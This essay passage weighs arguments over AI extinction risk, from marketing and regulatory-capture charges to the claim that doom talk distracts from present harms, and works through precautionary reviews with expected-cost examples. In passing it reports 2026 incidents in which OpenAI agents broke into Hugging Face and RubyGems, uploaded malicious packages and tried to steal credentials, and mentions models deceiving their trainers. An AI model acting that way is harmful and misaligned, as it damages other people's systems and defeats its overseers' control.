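The harm from too much caution is easy to miss because the people harmed seldom know it. A patient who dies for lack of a drug that nobody developed doesn't appear in any accident report. Erickson gives the example of nuclear power. He says America failed to build 100 plants after the film *The China Syndrome* and the accident at Three Mile Island, and that smoke killed people wherever utilities burned coal instead. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a similar case about jobs in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to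 Texas Public Radio, he argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of existential risk are overblown.

Testing the historical argument requires counting the warnings that came true as well as the false alarms. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* says that elites have panicked over every new technology from the printing press to television, "yet the world still turns". But warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer proved correct. The historical record also cannot include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

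Even a perfect record of false alarms leaves some risk. Suppose people had panicked over 100 earlier technologies and none had destroyed civilisation. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives (0 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 1%, for the next one. The estimate is crude, since hardly anyone thought television would cause extinction and AI may be more or less dangerous than the average invention. But a 1% chance of extinction would easily justify an inexpensive review. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it removed about two-fifths of that risk. The record of false alarms is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause than against a review.

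The examples are also dated. Lemoine and the columnist were reacting to what a chatbot had written, and Microsoft's chief technology officer could treat the marriage story as a bug to fix. The 2026 incidents concern what agents did to other people's computers. They don't make extinction likely, but critics can no longer attribute the alarm only to journalists who took a chatbot too seriously.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics have raised concerns in a level-headed way. They ask policymakers for sober analysis and oppose sweeping intervention, such as government surveillance of research. A study easily meets that request, and a test with published results probably does too if it doesn't cost much, but a pause does not.

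### Marketing

Anyone who warns that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses Amodei of promoting a doomerism that helps hype Anthropic's stock market flotation, reportedly at a value of $2 trillion. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, written from a very different political position, argues more generally that boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's awesome power. In its account, after years of hearing this from the industry, the public assumes that the people who build AI know best.

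Big Technology concluded that the warnings were "a massive failure" as a marketing attempt. It pointed out in September 2026 that politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations. The Defense Department was mocking effective altruism, and President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax. By November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, opponents were suing AI companies to make them stop.

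OpenAI also withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, as Zvi reported in *AI #188*. This is reasonable evidence that the company took the misbehaviour seriously, because a firm that was only pretending to see a danger would have sold the model. It is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because a company might also hold back an unreliable agent for fear of lawsuits or angry customers.

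Anthropic went public in November, so the warnings did not do the damage some had expected. Nobody can tell whether they raised or lowered the share price without knowing what investors would have paid otherwise. Internal plans that treated warnings as publicity would be much better evidence for the claim that the warnings are marketing, as would a rise in sales after each round of warnings. But some people who give these warnings have no AI product to promote. MIRI doesn't sell AI models, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak more freely.

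The people who resign may benefit even if their former employers don't. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, and adds that none of this invalidates the warnings. Jacob Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, which makes money a less likely motive for him, though it doesn't rule out a wish for attention.

### Rules that favour large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics accuse large AI developers of wanting strict safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. If an outside audit costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* describes the companies that raced ahead as pulling the ladder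 up behind them.

Exaggerated warnings most obviously harm models that anyone can download and modify. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block competing open-source projects. The article does not dismiss AI's harms in general, since it also describes AI-enabled warfare as alarming and calls for serious efforts to limit environmental damage.

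A company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the safety rules that hurt its rivals most, so the charge that its warnings serve an agenda doesn't require anyone to be lying. Judging the charge requires looking at what the company lobbies for. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been taking around Congress, which Zvi, in *AI #191*, described as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A weaker bill doesn't fit well with a plan to burden rivals with compliance costs, but it does fit another kind of capture, in which a company publicly asks for regulation and then makes sure that the regulation requires little of it. The bill's details would help distinguish the two, especially whether small developers are exempt and who approves the auditors.

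David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Vice President JD Vance have challenged Amodei on different grounds. As Erickson's programme sums it up, they ask why he is running an AI company if he really believes that AI could end humanity. The usual answer is that others would build it anyway, less carefully. Someone who believes that can run an AI company without hypocrisy, but the belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to run one. The challenge is a fair test of Amodei's consistency, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

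Some critics of the big developers don't want them left alone. The Blaze's *'Don't be evil' may be dead, but 'don't be Frankenstein' is alive* quotes Vance as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!" It also quotes Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. Huang's rule, like a conditional delay, puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it also lets the developer decide whether that burden has been met, so it wouldn't stop a company that wrongly believes its product is safe.

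### Effective altruism and control

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, *The Free Press* published an essay by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. The editors presented the essay as a counterweight to warnings they had published from Niall Ferguson, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, according to *The Free Press Journal*, an unrelated Indian newspaper.

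In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) criticises effective altruists, who rank competing needs by a common measure. He says this leads them to deny special priority to one's own country, the human species or people alive now. Their money and ideas reach both the institutions that build AI and those that seek to govern it. He concludes that they want to restrict ordinary Americans' access to the technology and decide its future themselves. He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claimed privileged insight into the future and the right to make others comply. He also treats Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur who promised to give away his fortune and went to prison for fraud, as a warning that such ideals can hide self-interest.

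Compact's *Misanthropic altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, and that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth when the company goes public. Effective altruists also fund work on global poverty, so the $1.25 billion overstates what they spend on AI. Still, an AI safety researcher may well depend on these funders, and one who concluded that the danger was small might reasonably worry about getting another grant.

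Some critics on the left also distrust effective altruism, but for nearly the opposite reason to Sankar, who fears that effective altruists will keep AI from the public. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, says that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build, and sees effective altruists as helping to legitimise the people who already own AI.

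Fear of AI is not rare outside effective altruism, so the movement is probably not its only source. Sanders and Bannon both want AI slowed down, and neither has any obvious tie to the movement. The medians of 5% and 10% in the surveys of AI researchers also suggest that the worry extends well beyond it. The movement's money may still have helped spread the fear. A more direct test of the charge that advocates want control would be to offer those who want embedded evaluators a team chosen by their critics. They should accept a competent team if they mainly want the danger examined, and refuse if they mainly want control.

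Zvi, who thinks the danger is real, calls the campaign against effective altruism an ad hominem attack meant to make people reject AI safety because they dislike its supporters. The comparison with Lenin fits that description, since it gives a reader no reason to think AI is safe. But Sankar's question about who should hold the power deserves an answer however large the risk is. If AI could kill everyone, it matters even more that the people who control it are accountable to the public.

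People who hold this view differ over what kind of review they would accept. Bolt (2026), in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy*, a sympathetic report of Sankar's remarks, favours targeted enforcement of existing law. That would punish a company after it broke a rule but wouldn't examine a danger that no law yet covers. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, would go further and follow the model of drone regulation, in which aviation safety experts and engineers spent years in a dull bureaucratic process studying realistic risks such as collisions with passenger jets. A government agency with its own specialists could examine loss of control in the same way, although Greenwood ranks that danger far below the ordinary ones.

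### When a motive is a reason to discount testimony

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. An honest insider would issue warnings for 80% of dangerous systems and, by mistake, for 20% of safe ones. After a warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Suppose the listener then learns that the insider profits from warnings and would have issued one 80% of the time whether the system was dangerous or safe. The warning is then no evidence of danger, so the estimate returns to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because learning about the insider's finances doesn't change how dangerous the system is.

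A sceptic can object that the original 10% also came from people with something to gain. If so, the listener should lower that figure too and look for evidence that doesn't depend on those people. Experts who share a funder or a social circle may also have copied their estimates from one another, so ten of their estimates are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Prospect complains that interviewers simply accept what AI researchers say about human extinction, although someone can know how to train a model without knowing much about how societies respond to it.

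Readers have most reason to discount a claim when it rests on the speaker's own judgement and the speaker gains from being believed. Hubinger's 10% estimate is such a claim, so it is fair to ask about his interests, although he has also admitted that his employer lacks a plan for superintelligence. Believing that the attack on Hugging Face happened takes much less trust, because the victim saw it and OpenAI had strong reason to wish it hadn't happened.

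The same standard applies to people who play the risk down. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Andreessen helped to found a political fund that campaigns against supporters of regulation. Sankar told an interviewer that Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he doesn't regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). His company therefore has business reasons to want powerful models with few restrictions on their use. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong. Even The Dossier grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere.

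## The view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and many others who work on AI ethics also suspect that AI companies profit from frightening stories. Unlike Sankar or Andreessen, they want those companies regulated much more strictly. They object to talk of extinction because they think it takes up attention needed for stricter regulation.

### Why they want to change the subject

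In Scientific American in 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms from AI that don't require superintelligence, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argues in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that today's harmful systems are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". Nobody has to guess the probability of a harm that has already happened, though someone who multiplies probability by severity will answer that a certain harm can still matter less than an unlikely one.

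Legislators, journalists and funders can deal with only so many problems at once, and companies have good reason to prefer a hypothetical one such as extinction, because nobody can sue over it until it happens, whereas a man arrested because of a faulty face match can sue now. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing their products as superintelligent instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they were lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that the big companies escape the rules altogether, while other critics use the term for strict rules that crush small rivals.

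Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the whole story of a godlike machine is a marketing scheme that helps billionaires seize natural resources and consolidate power. On this view, a company gains whether people expect the machine to save them or kill them, because both stories advertise the machine's power. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, write that talk of extinction also attracts investors and recruits, and lets executives call for regulation of future systems while the products they already sell escape it. Bristow and colleagues warn that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to.

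The critics also object to who gets to speak. Bender told *Prospect* that countering the companies' power takes "many different kinds of expertise", not only that of people who build AI. *Prospect* also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, who fears that rules built around a "future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of the global South. In Kenya, for example, misinformation was already doing damage before chatbots arrived. The paper argues that rich countries' fear of extinction encourages investment at the expense of poorer countries.

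### How ethics and safety became opposed camps

AI ethics and AI safety come from different disciplines. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and many people now in the field belong to a community that formed around reducing existential risk. People from the two fields often had little contact with each other. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had believed until that year that the two terms meant roughly the same thing. By November he was comparing the fields to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python (Häggström 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

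Some of the bad feeling was about jobs. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. Bristow and colleagues report that other researchers' careers also suffered because they raised the harms of algorithms. They often worked for companies that now invest in work on extinction risk, or at least claim to support it.

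The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Ethics researchers replied that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored the harm the industry was already doing. In June the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. The phrase "actual risks" presupposes that existential risks are not real, which is the point in dispute. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had voiced the worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms before ChatGPT existed.

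Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. However, the safety side already has the attention of presidents and newspapers, so it has little reason to make such calls.

He also accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. They quoted Hinton ranking the danger of machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" above that of biased AI, but left out his statement that bias is already doing harm and that people must tackle it urgently.

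Torres, in turn, distrusts safety advocates because they come from the same group of techno-optimistic movements as the accelerationists, and expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström sees some support for this in the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing. But he would prefer ethics and safety advocates to ally against the accelerationists, because both groups want caution. At the Munk Debate in June 2023, the ethicist Melanie Mitchell instead joined Yann LeCun in arguing that AI poses no existential risk, against the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

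### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles, interviews and blog posts. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - Hype and investment increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
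   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.

Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

Both premises are causal, but the argument depends mainly on premise 2, which assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Suppose people spend 100 hours on the dangers of AI, 90 on present harms and 10 on extinction, and alarming headlines then raise extinction's share to 30%. If the total stays at 100 hours, present harms drop to 70. But if the headlines also draw more people in and the total rises to 150, present harms get 105. They keep their original 90 hours if the total rises to about 129 (90/0.7). Häggström makes the same point about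 fixed and growing pools of attention, and says that only evidence can settle which is the case here.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt premise 1. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT led to both the increase in funding and the alarm about AI. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy on their industries by playing down risks, so AI executives would hardly need talk of extinction to do the same. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would be unlikely to do that. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

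Newsom's record answers the claim about legislation well, at least for one state. The tobacco comparison is weaker, since talk of doom might still give executives extra influence. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there can be trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a laboratory with a limited budget might have to choose between the two aims. One co-author, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the question because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

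Talk of extinction could be justified even if it does distract people. If the chance of extinction is negligible, any time spent on it is wasted, but if the chance is 10%, it may be reasonable to give other problems somewhat less attention. Häggström therefore thinks the dispute depends on whether the danger is real, and he complains that ethicists rarely explain why they think it isn't. Bristow and colleagues report the ethicists' reply that people who predict catastrophe assign probabilities to it without evidence and don't describe how it would happen.

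### Do frightening headlines crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

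One group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment included all three questions.

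The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale, with the adjusted P-value in brackets.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
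| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, about three or four of the 69 tests would still produce P-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and the adjustment allows for this.

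The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The distraction argument predicts such a drop, and this one only just missed statistical significance.

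The June experiment did not repeat the drop seen in May. Its estimate was +0.11, with a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, calculated from the unadjusted P-value of 0.45. A drop as large as May's is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

In June, participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact, which is odd if they took the existential statements to mean that everyone might die. Häggström cites another experiment, by Friedrich (2023), in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling ethics problems.

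Reading five headlines once is little exposure compared with years of news about doom. A study of public concern also can't show how institutions behave. Someone can worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same evening, but a foundation can spend each dollar only once and a newspaper has one front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

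### Money, laws and news coverage

Ethics organisations did not obviously lose funding after the alarm of spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, got $1.1 million over two years, having previously received $1 million over three. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

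Häggström concludes that AI ethics gained attention and resources on balance that year, but too much else changed at the same time to say why. The field might have gained more without the alarm about extinction, and its share of funding may have shrunk even as the amount it received grew.

Governments' actions give the distraction argument mixed support. President Biden's executive order on AI came seven months after the open letter and covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, fits the argument better. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to dealing with present harms. The House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers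 from more immediate dangers.

Evidence about newsrooms is thinner and mostly indirect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tracked Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 but stayed very low, and the British summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" also rose, when news outlets covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blamed a chatbot. Two years of talk about extinction had not stopped the public from noticing a present harm. Still, search data reflects readers' interests, so it is a poor guide to which stories editors leave out.

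### Which warnings move people to act

Even if talk of extinction takes no attention away from present harms, a campaign about it could persuade fewer people than a campaign about those harms. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

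Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly drawn messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the score for the whole mental health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so the results depend a lot on wording.

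The scores are relative, so a theme that people find persuasive can still come last if they like the other five better. The test also did not measure whether anyone went on to sign or call. Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the result, because they want to mobilise the public for AI regulation. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, and they hope that rules demanded for the sake of jobs and children will also reduce that danger. Because the result supports the strategy they already favoured, an independent test would be more convincing.

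The low score also weakens the distraction argument a little, because a subject that doesn't interest most people can't take much public attention away from anything else. It could still distract officials and donors, whom the survey did not study separately.

### Audits of systems already in use

Bender and Hanna also want investigations, but of systems that people already use. In an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, they ask policymakers to rely on research that will "keep the focus on the people hurt by this technology".

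For tenant-screening software, such a review might start with past decisions. Auditors would compare errors and rejections across groups of applicants, then find out what happened to some of the rejected applicants. Tenants would help decide what to look for, because they may know of harms that landlords and developers don't record. Gebru wants the public involved much earlier. Fakti.bg reports that she urges citizens to help decide which technologies companies should create, who should answer for them and what limits should apply.

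The case for an audit like this doesn't depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the software wrongly rejects 1,000 tenants a year, costing each of them $2,000, and an 80% chance that an audit would find the fault and get it fixed. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 × $2 million, or $800,000 a year, so an audit costing $100,000 is clearly worthwhile. The audit would be precautionary if a city ordered it before letting landlords use the software, but it is a remedy if there is already proof of harm.

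Safety advocates also want outside examiners to have access to the companies' systems, but the two kinds of examiner look at different things. An evaluator at Anthropic who checks whether a model deceives its trainers will not learn which tenants a landlord's software turned away, and an audit of last year's rejections will not cover a model still in training.

The runaway agents of 2026 concern both camps. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. Researchers who uncovered the intrusion said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI insisted their actions were "benign". A safety researcher can treat this as an early case of lost control, while someone who shares Gebru's view can treat it as a faulty product that intruded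 on other people's systems and ask whether existing law makes OpenAI liable. Either could ask for an outside investigation in which the people who run RubyGems take part.

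## The view that investigation should come before a verdict

An audit of tenant-screening software is easy to justify because the software may well be wronging people already. Some people also want to investigate dangers they think probably don't exist. They aren't sure, and the result would change what they think developers should do.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) says that most experts who warn that AI may threaten humanity's existence do not claim that this is likely, only that the risk is unclear and therefore cannot be dismissed. The three law professors give no count to support "most", and Druzin signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But their claim is consistent with both surveys of AI researchers, in which at least half of the respondents put the chance of disaster at 10% or lower.

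### Paying to find out

An invented example shows why someone who thinks a system is almost certainly safe might still want a review. Suppose a developer has a new AI system, and measure every cost in the same made-up units:

- Releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of 1,000.
- Holding any system back costs 20, because people go without its benefits.
- A review costs 2.
- The review catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The developer holds back whatever the review flags and releases the rest.

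If the chance of danger is 1%, releasing the system without a review has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and holding it back costs 20. The expected cost with a review is the sum of four amounts:

- 2 for the review itself
- 0.01 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.16 for holding back a dangerous system
- 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2 for releasing a dangerous system that the review missed
- 0.99 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.98 for holding back a safe system

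The total is 6.14, so reviewing costs the least. For any other probability *p*, releasing costs 1,000*p*, holding back still costs 20, and reviewing costs 4 + 214*p*.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Release it | Review it first | Hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.2 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 6.1 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 14.7 | 20 |
| 20% | 200 | 46.8 | 20 |

Review is the best option when the chance of danger is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. Below that range, danger is too unlikely to be worth checking for. Above it, the dangerous systems that the review misses would do so much harm that the developer would do better to hold everything back.

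With these numbers, someone who is 99% sure that the system is safe should want the review, and someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous should want to hold it back without one. A request for a review is therefore better evidence that the speaker thinks disaster is unlikely than that they expect it. It doesn't reliably show what any particular speaker believes, though, because someone who would prefer a ban may ask for a review as the most they can get.

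The review's result isn't a prediction of disaster either. Out of 10,000 systems with a 1% chance of being dangerous, 100 are dangerous, and the review flags 80 of them along with 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. A flagged system has only a 7.5% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 1,070). But holding it back is still worthwhile, because that means a loss of 20, while releasing it would mean an expected loss of about 75.

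Critics object that supporters understate the cost of a review, which includes the months that people wait for the product as well as the examiners' fees. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes US government guidance that let regulators put off a decision while they gathered data, but warned that both the delay and the data-gathering have costs. In the example, someone who puts the danger at 1% should pay up to 5.86 for the review, almost three times its assumed price. If the review costs 10, it is the cheapest choice only for someone who puts the danger between about 1.5% and 3.7%. If it costs more than 13.7, it is never the cheapest choice. The objection is a good one against a slow or expensive review, and supporters can answer it only by giving a price that includes the delay.

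False alarms can also make a review worse than no review. If the examiners are so worried that they flag half of all safe systems instead of a tenth, the expected loss at a 1% chance of danger rises to 14.06, which is higher than the expected loss from releasing the system without a review. Critics therefore have a point when they suspect that alarmed examiners would in effect impose a halt. Supporters could test this by giving the examiners systems known to be harmless and counting how many they flag.

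Higher stakes can make holding a system back a better choice than reviewing it. If the loss from a dangerous system is 10,000 instead of 1,000, a review has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of danger is between about 0.05% and 0.8%. Someone who still puts that probability at 1% should now hold the system back, since the expected loss is 20, compared with 24.14 for a review and 100 for release. If the review caught 99% of dangerous systems, its expected loss would fall to about 5.2. People who think that a catastrophe is unlikely but would be enormous can therefore consistently settle for a review only if it is very accurate.

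### Weak and strong precaution

The idea of acting before there is proof has a long history in environmental law, where lawyers call it the precautionary principle. EnvJustice's *Precautionary principle* (2015) quotes two official versions, one of them from the Rio Declaration of 1992. In that declaration, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, they should not put off cost-effective precautions merely because the science is uncertain. This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out one reason for inaction but doesn't require any particular action.

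The European Union's 2000 version of the precautionary principle applies when the science is uncertain but a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. An investigation therefore comes first, and precautions follow only if it finds something to worry about. This is the official version closest to a precautionary review.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger form of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they said that people should take precautions against a threat even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. They took this position because they believed existing regulation, especially regulation based on risk assessment, had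 failed to protect people and the environment, according to IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a common charge that the principle is either vacuous or irrational. Its weak form seems vacuous because hardly anyone openly insists on complete certainty before acting, and its strong form seems irrational because precautions carry risks of their own. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. For instance, banning an AI system that diagnoses disease might lead to deaths, so someone who had to avoid every possible harm could neither allow the system nor ban it.

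Defenders reply that the weak form of the precautionary principle rules out using a lack of proof as a reason not to act, as people did for years with asbestos. By the time there was proof that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. Defenders add that most strong forms apply only to serious threats, and that regulating seldom does as much harm as failing to regulate. This second reply is less convincing for AI than for asbestos, because many people expect AI's benefits to be enormous too.

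The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a developer who must show that a product is safe has a reason to gather information about it. If the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the developer may prefer not to investigate. Putting this burden on the developer means it has to meet some agreed standard, not prove safety with absolute certainty.

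In the economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, the evidence needed depends on how serious the threat is and how drastic the remedy would be. He adds that people should accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. A plausible suspicion may therefore be enough to justify a review, because the review will help to show whether the suspicion is correct. A ban on building a system needs a stronger case at the start, because it produces much less information about whether that system would have been dangerous.

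Another argument for waiting is that it keeps choices open. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A company that holds back a model's files can still release them next year, but it can't recall them once thousands of people have copied them. However, waiting can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of someone who needed a treatment that AI would have found, so the option has to be worth more than what people lose in the meantime.

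### When nobody can supply a probability

The invented example assumed that someone knew the chance of danger. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. When people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is, economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

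For the worst of these cases, Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005). He wrote that when people face catastrophic risks to which they can't assign probabilities, they may do best to identify each option's worst outcome and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein meant the principle as a narrow replacement for the precautionary principle, which he attacks throughout *Laws of Fear*, the book where the proposal appeared. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gave a political reason for a similar rule. Politicians may delay precautions without good reason because the costs are immediate and the benefits may not arrive until the distant future.

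The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is clearly better. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner sets four conditions for using the rule:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The people choosing care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
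- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

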